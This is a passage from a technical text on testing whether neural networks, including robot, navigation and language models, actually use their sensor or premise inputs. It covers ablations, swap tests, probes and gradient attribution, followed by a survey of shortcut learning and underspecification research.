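The Room-to-Room simulator also helped blind agents, because an agent there jumps between fixed viewpoints, usually four to six times per route, and can't get stuck on furniture. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) moved the same routes into continuous 3D spaces, where an average route takes about 56 small actions. The full agent succeeded in 20% of episodes in unfamiliar homes. Success fell to 0% without any vision, 4% without depth images, 17% without colour images and 17% without instructions. The agent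 now needed vision, mainly because depth images helped it avoid collisions, but removing the instructions lowered its success rate by only three percentage points.

A strong blind baseline is evidence of a flaw in the dataset, because it shows that a good score doesn't require the missing input. It doesn't prove that a particular network given the full input ignores that input. The network may depend heavily on images even if it could have scored as well without them.

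A test that measures only success rate can also make a useful sensor look useless. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained LSTM agents whose only sensor measured their own movement. In unfamiliar houses, these agents reached a given point 95.1% of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera in another study (94.0%). But their score for path efficiency was much lower, at 62.9% compared with 83.0%.

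### Removing an input from a trained network

A tester can check whether a particular network uses an input by removing that input while the network runs, without changing its weights. Researchers often do this on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks with four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). *DeRail* (2026) replaced the camera images with a uniform image, and average success fell to at most 1.9% for every policy it tested. Removing the instruction can have far less effect. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with an empty instruction as with the real one.

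How much a model relies on its instructions depends largely on the dataset. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on LIBERO without any instructions. It succeeded on 90.2% of Spatial episodes (97.8% for the full model), 99.6% of Object episodes (98.8%) and 86.0% of Long episodes (92.0%). In those suites each scene goes with one task, so the model can infer the task from the image. In the Goal suite, where several tasks share a scene, the model trained without instructions succeeded on 9.8% of episodes, compared with 97.4% for the full model.

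A uniform image is unlike anything in the training data, so a network might fail because its input is strange, even if it could do the task without the information in the image. To reduce this problem, the tester can substitute a realistic image from another episode or train the network to handle missing images.

A test of whether a network needs an input has to let the network control the robot, because error on recorded demonstrations may not show that the input matters. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a policy that had no readings of the robot arm's own state. It failed when it controlled the arm, although its error on recorded demonstrations was 0.93 to 1.03 times that of the full policy.

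### PredVLA and its exact open-loop version

*PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) presents a recurrent policy with 0.68 million trainable parameters that avoids the strange-input problem because its observations can be switched off exactly. Its hidden state depends on the previous hidden state, the instruction and a vector of adjustable variables $c_t$, but not directly on any observation. The network predicts the camera features, the arm's readings and the next action from the hidden state.

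Observations enter only through the errors in these predictions. At each step, the policy takes its last 40 steps and computes

$$E = \sum_t \left[\varepsilon_{\text{image}}(t) + \varepsilon_{\text{arm}}(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c_t - \bar{c}_t\rVert^2\right]$$

The first two terms are mean squared prediction errors. In the third, $\bar{c}_t$ is the value of $c_t$ that the network generates by itself, so this term discourages large corrections. The policy then adjusts $c$ by ten steps of gradient descent on $E$, recomputes its hidden states and acts. This resembles a filter's correction step.

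With zero steps of gradient descent, $c_t$ stays equal to $\bar{c}_t$, so the observations can't affect the actions. The weights and the instruction don't change, and the network never receives an unfamiliar input. The table compares the versions with and without gradient descent.

| LIBERO suite | Success with observations | Success without observations |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 80.2% | 73.8% |
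| Goal | 88.1% | 78.5% |
| Object | 90.3% | 78.1% |
| Long | 40.6% | 28.0% |

Without observations, the policy kept about nine-tenths of its successes on the three suites of short tasks, so those tasks need little feedback. It lost nearly a third of its successes on the long tasks, where errors have more time to build up. In *DeRail*, performance collapsed without images because the policies had come to depend on them, so the collapse doesn't show that the tasks require images.

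Sawada and Kasahara also trained versions without the adjustable variables. The first learned to predict its observations in training, but its design prevented it from using them while running. It averaged 63.9% on the short suites. When a similar network received the observations directly and no longer predicted them, success fell to 11.6%, and an ordinary LSTM of the same size reached 11.7%. The networks that received observations did far worse than the one that did not, so a low score alone can't show that a network is ignoring its inputs. These two networks may have used their observations badly, like the driving policies that copied past actions.

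These results come from one simulated arm, with a separate network for each suite. An ordinary LSTM or GRU has no such switch because its observations and actions enter the same update.

### Swapped observations

A more direct test for such networks is to run one up to step $t$, keep its hidden state and the latest action fixed, and replace the observation $o_t$ with a real observation $o'_t$ from another position. The response score is the change in the estimate divided by the difference between the two positions:

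$$R_t = \frac{\hat{x}_t(o'_t) - \hat{x}_t(o_t)}{x'_t - x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are the positions where the sensor took the two readings. Because each reading contains noise, the tester averages the score over many swaps. The average is 0 for action-only tracking and 1 for observation copying. For a linear filter, the average equals the gain, so the ideal score in the corridor is 0.095 once the gain has settled.

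The tester should compare $R_t$ with the ideal gain at the same step. A score of 0.01 is right for the first move from a known start but far too low after 50 moves. The tester must also use the ideal gain for the conditions in which the robot will work. On clean data the ideal gain is zero, so a score of zero there would not reveal a problem.

A single swap has a small effect even on a good filter. If the tester shifts ten readings in a row by a metre, the filter's estimate moves by

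$$1 - (1 - 0.095)^{10} \approx 0.63 \text{ metres}$$

while action-only tracking still doesn't respond. The shift should be small enough to be plausible. A well-designed nonlinear filter may reject a reading that is five metres from its prediction, which would look like blindness.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports similar swaps on robot policies, in which OpenVLA-OFT received an instruction from a different task. On the Object suite, it carried out the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes and the instructed one in at most 1%. It followed instructions on the Goal suite, where they are the only cue to the task. A second model, $\pi_{0.5}$, did not ignore the instruction on the Object suite, so this behaviour comes from how developers train a policy and isn't inherent in the task.

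*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested robot policies by changing the scene. When the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing that the robot was meant to pick up, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. A policy that fails this test may still use the camera image to recognise a familiar scene, then repeat a memorised movement. Testers therefore have to change the feature that the output should depend on, such as the object's position.

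Wrong readings can do much more damage than missing ones, so the damage is a poor measure of how much a network gains from correct readings. When Sawada and Kasahara replaced a quarter of the arm readings with readings from an unrelated episode, success on the Object suite fell by 49.7 points. Switching off all observations lowered it by only 12.2 points. Replacing half the images changed success by less than five points on any of the short suites. The response score avoids part of this problem because it measures whether the estimate moves towards the substituted position, and how far.

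### Noise sweeps

In a noise sweep, the tester runs the network with several levels of execution noise and plots the typical error against time. A useful summary compares the error after $t$ moves with the error after $2t$:

$$\beta = \log_2 \frac{e_{2t}}{e_t}$$

With action-only tracking, $\beta$ is 0.5 when execution noise is random and 1 when there is a steady slip. If the network corrects its estimate, $\beta$ falls to zero as the error levels off.

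The runs have to be long enough for the error of action-only tracking to exceed the filter's. With noise of 10 centimetres per move, this happens after about ten moves, when the error of action-only tracking passes the filter's final error of 0.31 metres. With noise of 1 centimetre, the filter's error levels off at 0.22 metres, and action-only tracking takes about 500 moves to reach that error. In a test of 100 moves, action-only tracking would have an error of only 0.10 metres and look like the better method.

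A plateau in the error curve can also be misleading. In a ten-metre corridor, even action-only tracking has a limited error if the network never outputs a position outside the corridor. Observation copying has a flat error curve from the first step. The tester also has to vary the sensor noise to distinguish copying from filtering.

A network that uses its sensor may also show growth, because it may fail on test runs longer than its training runs. Testing first at the training length, with different amounts of execution noise, helps to distinguish this from a failure to use the sensor.

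### Disturbing the hidden state

Another test runs two copies of the network on the same inputs, changes the hidden state of one copy at step $t$, and measures how much of the resulting difference in the estimates remains $k$ steps later:

$$C_k = \frac{|\hat{x}'_{t+k} - \hat{x}_{t+k}|}{|\hat{x}'_t - \hat{x}_t|}$$

In the corridor filter, $C_k = (1-K)^k$, so 37% of the difference remains after ten moves. Action-only tracking preserves the whole difference, and observation copying removes it in one step.

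Recovery from a disturbance doesn't prove that a network used its observations. The nonlinear networks that Chung and colleagues tested recovered without receiving any. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) found the same in networks that classify strings of symbols. Their hidden states formed clusters, and disturbed states converged to the expected values within a few steps. A larger displacement could move the state into a neighbouring cluster, where it would remain.

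A better disturbance is to replace the hidden state with one from another run in which the robot was a metre further along. This state represents a valid position, so the network can't detect the error from the state alone. The tester then continues the run twice from this state, first with the true readings and then with every reading increased by a metre to match it. If the network works as a filter, its position estimate gradually returns to the true position in the first case and stays a metre ahead in the second. If it tracks position from actions alone, its estimate stays a metre ahead in both.

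The tester can also stop new observations from entering memory. *MemJev* (2026) did this with a robot system that watches a demonstration and then chooses a series of subgoals. When its recurrent state was frozen after the demonstration, the system matched the normal version for the first 12 seconds and then fell behind, so its later decisions depended on what it saw while working. Clearing the memory is a different test, which ruins action-only tracking but does not affect observation copying, because copying uses no memory. The blind navigators of Wijmans and colleagues failed almost completely without memory, and they performed better with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps.

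### Changing the behaviour policy

In this test, the tester changes the policy that chooses the actions but keeps the building, motors and sensors the same. The tester then divides the error under the new policy by the error under the old one. A ratio far above 1 suggests that the network had been inferring the state from patterns in the old policy's actions. In the maze study by Jonschkowski and colleagues, the LSTM's error rate rose from 6% to over 80%.

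A network that tracks using only actions passes this test because it adds up the commands correctly whoever gives them. A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't show that a network uses its sensor. A high ratio doesn't always mean that the network relied on the old driver's habits, because a new driver may also visit unfamiliar places. The tester can reduce this problem by having the new driver follow the old routes at different speeds. The tester can also train another network on the new driver's data. If that network does well, the new sequences are not harder in themselves.

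### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity, such as the robot's position, from a network's hidden state. Its score is often the share of that quantity's variance that it explains. On clean data, a high score doesn't show that the network uses its sensor. An action-only tracker, which ignores the sensor, also has the robot's exact position in its hidden state on such data, so a linear probe would explain 100% of the variance.

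The blind navigators show how much information such a hidden state can hold. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell from an agent's memory whether its last action had caused a collision, and it was right 98% of the time. They also decoded maps of the free space around the agent's route. The agents had neither a camera nor a collision sensor, but they could detect a collision because a forward command had produced an unusual movement. A researcher who found the same maps in an agent with a camera might wrongly conclude that they came from the camera's images.

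A probe can answer the question if the commands no longer determine the position. Suppose the tester repeats the same 100 commands many times with execution noise. The final positions then differ by about a metre, only because of the slips. An action-only tracker ends every run in the same hidden state, so a probe explains none of the variance. With observation copying, a probe explains 50%, because the reading's noise is as large as the variation in position. With the ideal filter it explains

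$$1 - \frac{0.095}{1.0} \approx 90\%$$

The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) studied FloWM, a world model that has to remember coloured blocks sliding around a room. After 70 camera frames, the model received only the agent's actions. A probe with 7 million parameters that could read the whole memory found 89% of the blocks outside the field of view. A linear probe with 1,282 parameters that read one memory cell at a time found 66%. The larger probe probably computed some of the positions by combining information from several cells, but the probes differed in both size and how much of the memory they could read at once, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

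In the same experiment, FloWM received no images, yet with the large probe it scored eight points higher on blocks that would have been in view than on blocks out of view. This gap falsely suggested that the model was using observations. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute it to the model writing its own predicted images back into memory.

### Attribution to past observations

Attribution methods estimate how much each input affected an output. One common method uses gradients, which show how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. In the corridor filter, the gradient of the estimate at step $n$ with respect to the reading at an earlier step $t$ is

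$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_n}{\partial o_t} = K(1-K)^{n-t}$$

The latest reading therefore has a weight of 0.095, and each older reading has about 10% less weight than the one after it. A tester could compare a trained network's gradients with these weights.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *POPGym Arcade*, used gradients to study recurrent agents in simple video games. Their recall density is the share of the total gradient that belongs to each observation:

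$$\delta(t) = \frac{\lVert \partial Q_n / \partial o_t \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert \partial Q_n / \partial o_i \rVert}$$

$Q_n$ is the agent's prediction of future reward at step $n$ (the full definition sums the gradients for all possible actions). In versions of the games where the latest image showed everything the agents needed, their gradients were still spread over the whole game. Even in the best case, balancing a pole on a cart, about half the density was on old observations with no useful information.

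These gradients reflected real effects. When Wang and colleagues added noise to one observation in a fixed recording, the agent's preferred action could still change 50 steps later. An agent can therefore be very sensitive to its observations without using them well.

Recall density can also make a network that barely uses its observations look normal. The shares always add up to 1, so a network whose gradients are a thousand times too small can have the same recall density as an ideal filter. The tester should therefore also report the gradients before normalization. Gradients describe only the effect of very small changes, so a swap test is more reliable for a network that ignores a change of a centimetre but responds to one of a metre.

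### A navigation agent on a real robot

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, combined several of these tests to find out whether an agent driving a wheeled robot predicts and corrects as a Kalman filter does. The agent's GRU received colour images, range scans, wheel odometry, a position estimate from laser-based localisation and the previous action. The agent learned in simulation to drive to a given point, and the team then ran 262 episodes in a real building.

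To compare faulty odometry with changes in how the robot moves, they needed a common scale. They took 1,000 action sequences of five seconds each and measured how far apart the robot's paths were in the normal and altered simulators:

$$D = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t,k}\lVert p_{t,k} - \bar{p}_{t,k}\rVert$$

Here $K$ is the number of sequences and $T$ the number of steps in each, while $p$ and $\bar{p}$ are the positions in the two simulators. They then plotted the agent's success rate against $D$. Odometry noise lowered the success rate most. Changes in the robot's response time and damping lowered it almost as much for the agent trained with realistic motion. That agent succeeded in 92.5% of real episodes, compared with 10% for one trained with instant changes of speed.

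The hidden state also contained information about future movement. A linear probe predicted the robot's position about six seconds ahead with an error of 0.77 metres. The error fell to 0.44 metres when the probe also received the goal and one later action.

Janny and colleagues conclude that the agent probably learned something like prediction and correction. Their evidence is fairly strong for prediction but weaker for correction, because an agent that only added up its own movements, which odometry measures, would also be very sensitive to odometry noise. A more direct test would be to keep the odometry fixed, swap the range scan, and check whether the agent's estimate of the goal's relative position, which the network already outputs, changes.

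They also used Shapley values, which divide the credit for success among the inputs according to how much each contributes. Odometry and range scans received most of the credit, while colour images, localisation and previous actions received much less. The scans clearly matter, but perhaps for avoiding obstacles rather than correcting the position. The low value for localisation is also hard to interpret, because an input with little average influence can still be essential in the last metre. When the team replaced the laser-based position estimate with one based on camera images, success fell from 100% to 42.9%, mainly because the robot didn't stop accurately enough.

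Clearing the robot's memory had mixed effects. The standard setup cleared it once, within two metres of the goal, and had a 100% success rate. Without that step, success was only 40%. But success fell to 85% when the team cleared the memory every 30 seconds, and to 75% when they cleared it every 3 seconds. The memory helped the robot keep track of where it had been, but could make it stop too early.

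### Expected results in the corridor

The table gives the results each test should produce for the three candidate rules. The filter has a constant gain of 0.095. The execution noise is 10 centimetres per move and the sensor noise is one metre, except where a row mentions clean runs.

| Test | Full filtering | Action-only tracking | Observation copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error over 100 moves, compared with the best blind network | 82% lower | The same | About twice as high |
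| One reading swapped for one from a metre further along | Estimate moves 0.095 m | No change | Estimate moves 1 m |
| Ten readings in a row shifted by a metre | Estimate moves 0.63 m | No change | Estimate moves 1 m |
| Typical error as runs get longer | Levels off at 0.31 m | Keeps growing, 1.0 m after 100 moves | Stays at 1 m |
| Sensor noise tripled | Error rises to 0.70 m | No change | Error rises to 3 m |
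| Stored estimate displaced by a metre, after ten more moves | 0.37 m remains | 1 m remains | Nothing remains |
| New driver on the same routes | No change | No change | No change |
| Position probe on clean runs with exact readings | Explains 100% | Explains 100% | Explains 100% |
| Position probe after 100 identical commands with slips | Explains 90% | Explains 0% | Explains 50% |
| Gradient with respect to the latest reading | 0.095 | 0 | 1 |
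| Gradient with respect to the reading ten steps earlier | 0.035 | 0 | 0 |

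## Shortcut learning as a failure of generalisation

The three corridor rules get the same score on clean runs with exact readings, and their scores differ only when conditions change. Researchers have found the same pattern in image classifiers, language models and robot policies, many of which have no actions or hidden state, so shortcuts are not unique to recurrent networks.

### Four classes of decision rule

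Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Their example is a network that has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. The table adds a corridor example for each class of rule, assuming that moves and readings are exact in training.

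| Class | Training data | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test | Stars and moons | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Fails | Fails | Fails | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | Always answer "4 metres" |
| Overfitting | Passes | Fails | Fails | Memorise the training images | Memorise the training runs |
| Shortcut | Passes | Passes | Fails | Go by location, or count white pixels | Add up the commands |
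| Intended solution | Passes | Passes | Passes | Go by shape | Correct the prediction with the reading |

Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard network with three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. It sorted new images of the same kind easily, but did no better than guessing when the stars and moons swapped places, because it had learned location instead of shape. The network would have passed a test that varied only the size of the objects, although that test would have exposed a network that counted pixels.

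Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on which out-of-distribution tests the tester runs. Geirhos and colleagues ask for tests that have a clear shift in the data, have a well-defined intended solution and are hard enough that most current models fail. The last condition suits researchers who have limited time and want to find new weaknesses, but an engineer approving a robot should keep a test for slipping wheels even if every current network passes it.

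Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer navigate the maze once the researchers controlled for odour. The lesson for machine learning is to credit a network with a sophisticated ability only after ruling out simpler explanations.

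### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same error on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights, then determine which of these models training produces.

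Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ the average number of days for which a person is infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine this difference but not the two values. A rate of 0.3 with a period of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days. The share of the population infected at the peak is

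$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

which is 30% for the ten-day period and 4.5% for the two-day period. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting began.

They found the same ambiguity in large image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, with different random seeds. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger network, from one copy already trained on about 300 million images. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

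| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored nearly the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on corrupted ones, so choosing the best copy by the usual test would not have helped to find one that handled corrupted images well.

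D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best rule for the training data is wrong for the intended use. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the image, so a network that minimises training error has to use the ink.

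Both kinds of failure can occur in the corridor, along with the incomplete learning described earlier:

| Training runs | Action-only tracking compared with a filter that uses the sensor | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact moves, noisy readings | Lower error | Structural |
| Exact moves, exact readings | Same error | Underspecification |
| Slipping wheels, informative camera | Higher error | Incomplete learning |

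An engineer can look for underspecification by training several networks with different seeds and testing them while the wheels slip. If some networks still work and others fail, the training data did not determine which rule they learned. If all of them fail, the cause is less certain, because training may produce the same shortcut every time even when a better rule fits the data equally well.

### Why training favours simple rules

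Gradient descent tends to learn simple functions first, which researchers call simplicity bias. What counts as simple depends on the network and its inputs. In the star-and-moon images, the location rule needs only addition and subtraction. The network adds the brightness of the top-right and bottom-left quarters, subtracts that of the other two, and outputs "star" if the result is positive. Recognizing a shape wherever it appears takes a more complicated calculation. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector everywhere in the image, which makes shape easy to detect and location hard. Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would prevent the shortcut.

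In their work on priming, Wen and colleagues analyse this bias when a linear function and a more complicated one both fit the training data but differ widely elsewhere. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they prove that at some point in training the network closely follows the linear function, even outside the training range, though it may have stopped doing so by the end of training.

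Their experiment with two curves is consistent with this. Without a hint, the network that learned $1.5x^5 + 2x$ between 0 and 1 had a typical error of 18.1 between 1 and 2. A straight line continuing from $x = 1$ at the curve's slope would have an error of about 15. With $x^5$ as a hint, which made the correct function simple, the network's error was 0.24.

The same bias towards simple functions probably helps networks generalise at all. There are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences of 100 coin flips. A network that learns from a million of them could fit those perfectly and give arbitrary answers for the rest. The bias makes a consistent rule more likely. In the corridor, it helps a network add up command sequences it has never received, which is what the designer wants while the wheels grip.

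Removing the bias would therefore be a poor remedy for shortcuts. Engineers can instead use convolution, priming or built-in filters to make the intended rule simpler, or add execution noise to make the shortcut fail during training.

Once a network has learned a simple rule, gradient starvation can keep it from learning another. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". After an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn a second cue that predicts the food equally well.

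### Language inference without the premise

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment) or false (contradiction), or leaves it open (neutral). In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network could find the answer without the premise by training a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions, on the hypotheses alone. This is a blind baseline like those used for navigation. The table gives accuracy in percent on four of their ten datasets.

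| Dataset | Always the most common label | Hypothesis only | Best published system in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | 35.5 | 55.5 | 80.6 |
| SPR | 65.4 | 86.6 | 80.6 |
| SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |

The largest gain was on SNLI, for which crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote a hypothesis for each label. Captions usually describe people doing things, and an easy way to contradict one is to write that the person is asleep. In the SNLI data that Poliak and colleagues examined, 88% of hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, as were all those containing "Nobody".

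SPR is different because some of its hypotheses, such as that some experts were sentient, are statements a reader can accept without any premise. Poliak and colleagues separate this kind of world knowledge from accidental patterns in how people wrote a dataset. World knowledge remains valid in new texts, just as a building's layout stays the same when a robot gets a new driver.

*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tested whether networks given both sentences use the premise, by replacing every premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, was still 23.3 points more accurate on hypotheses with known giveaways than on those without, so it was relying on the hypothesis. *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes training that discourages this. The training lowered accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test by less than six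 points, a loss that would make the improved network look worse on a leaderboard.

Underspecification also occurs here. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on MultiNLI. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% when they had to recognize, for example, that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites evidence that the copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words occupy separate basins, or low regions, of the training loss. Further training may therefore not easily move a copy from relying on shared words to using sentence structure.

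### Later inference benchmarks

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) tried to build a dataset without such shortcuts. Writers received a premise and a label, and had to produce a hypothesis that a strong model would misjudge. Other people checked the examples that fooled the model. The researchers then trained a stronger model and repeated the process, completing three rounds. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent; guessing would score about 33.

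| Input and training data | SNLI | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, all datasets | 92.6 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Hypothesis only, all datasets | 71.4 | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Hypothesis only, SNLI and MultiNLI | 71.8 | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |

Patterns that gave away answers in the older datasets did not help on the new tests, as the last row shows. But the new training data had its own patterns, which raised hypothesis-only accuracy well above chance. In rounds 2 and 3, including the premise improved accuracy by less than three points. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gain to the difficulty of the questions, since models trained on the new data did well on the older tests.

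Replacing human writers with language models made the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting data, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict a caption about some other activity. These models date from 2023, and the researchers did not filter their output, so newer models or careful filtering might produce better data.

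Fine-tuned language models can also learn subtler patterns. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that in entailed pairs, the hypothesis tends to contain a more common verb or predicate than the premise does. Fine-tuning on such data made models rely more on this pattern, and they did poorly on pairs that reversed it. Hypothesis-only models are still used, for example as part of the training method in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

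### Transformers that skip the steps

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use "shortcut" in another sense, for a way to reach the right answer with fewer successive calculations. They study machines with a finite number of states:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the state, $\sigma_t$ the latest input and $\delta$ a fixed rule. When the inputs are moves, this is action-only tracking in a world where every move succeeds. A recurrent network can apply $\delta$ once per input, whereas a transformer processes the whole sequence at once and usually has far fewer layers than there are inputs. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that is correct for every sequence of length $T$ but whose depth grows more slowly than $T$.

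Their general construction combines the moves before working out the state. Take a corridor of four cells with a wall at each end. A move to the right takes a robot from cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 to cells 2, 3, 4 and 4, and a move to the left takes it to cells 1, 1, 2 and 3. For the sequence right, right, left, right, the calculation is:

| Layer | Moves combined | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 | From cell 4 |
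|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, right | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Left, right | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | All four | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that started in cell 1 therefore ends in cell 3. Each layer doubles the number of moves covered, so 100 moves need about seven layers instead of 100 steps.

Some tasks need even fewer layers. For parity, one layer can count the switch's flips and check whether the count is odd. For a corridor of any length, two layers are enough if the network detects the most recent contact with a wall. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed depth is enough for every machine that breaks down into simple counters and resettable memories. For other machines, such as one that tracks the order of five objects, no fixed depth works at every input length with reasonable width and precision, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

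Transformers can find such solutions through ordinary training. Liu and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every machine, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. But training was unstable, and some runs got worse as it continued.

The learned solutions failed on unusual sequences. In the parity task, each training input was a flip with probability one half, so a sequence of 100 inputs nearly always contained between 35 and 65 flips. When Liu and colleagues made flips more or less common, accuracy fell, and it was lower for counts that were rare in training. This suggests that the network counts the flips and has learned whether a count is odd or even only for counts that were common in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. LSTMs remained perfectly accurate in both tests.

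The theoretical shortcut makes no errors, but a network that has only partly learned it also has a shortcut in the usual sense. Such a network depends on a count, which an LSTM doesn't need because it can store one bit and flip it. Recurrent networks can easily flip a stored bit and transformers can easily count, so they fail under different conditions.

Liu and colleagues guided transformers to the step-by-step solution by having them write out each state and attend mostly to recent ones. These transformers were also perfect on longer sequences, but they were slower because they could no longer process all the steps in parallel. Large language models now routinely write out intermediate steps before answering. Recurrence alone doesn't guarantee success, since many of the affine recurrent networks that Chung and colleagues tested in 2026 lost track of the state on long sequences.

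### Tests for a world model

A network can predict the next move accurately without tracking the state. In a corridor of 100 cells, a robot can move both left and right from all but the two end cells. A model that always predicted "either move is possible" would be right in 98% of cells without tracking the robot's position.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test a model by comparing the continuations it allows after different sequences of moves. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models nearly always proposed legal turns but did poorly on these comparisons. The street map implied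 by their output contained streets that don't exist, and the models often failed when a detour took them off the expected route.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits. It predicted them well, but it did not apply Newton's laws after further training on related physics tasks. Its behaviour suggested that it used separate rules of thumb for different tasks. Both studies used models trained specifically for the experiments, so they show that good prediction can coexist with a poor model of the world, but not that it always does.

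### Larger models and more varied data

Larger pretrained models have reduced some shortcuts. On a version of SNLI without the known give-aways, RoBERTa reached 84.5% accuracy before any training on the adversarial data of Nie and colleagues, compared with 72.7% for an earlier system. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, but copies of BiT still differed more from one another on these images than on ordinary ones. On images with altered contrast, they also differed more than copies of ResNet-50 did.

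In robotics, the structure of a dataset can matter more than its size. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task found only in another part.

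Each laboratory tends to use its own room, cameras and tasks, so the background can reveal the task. Let $u$ stand for the factors that should determine the action, such as the instruction, and $v$ for an irrelevant factor, such as the camera's viewpoint. Xing and colleagues measure the link between them by their mutual information $I$, divided by the average of their entropies. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, this is

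$$\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of the tasks and viewpoints within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, $C$ is zero and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to one third.

The mutual information is one bit in both cases because the viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset. More variety makes this bit less useful, since the policy also has to choose among four tasks. Overlap between the sub-datasets can reduce the mutual information to zero.

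In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three types of policy on data that paired certain viewpoints with certain object positions, then tested them on the opposite pairings. More varied viewpoints within each sub-dataset, and smaller differences between the sub-datasets, reduced shortcuts in all three. One of them, $\pi_0$, had been extensively pretrained and still learned shortcuts. But when they increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, success on new pairings fell to zero, because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

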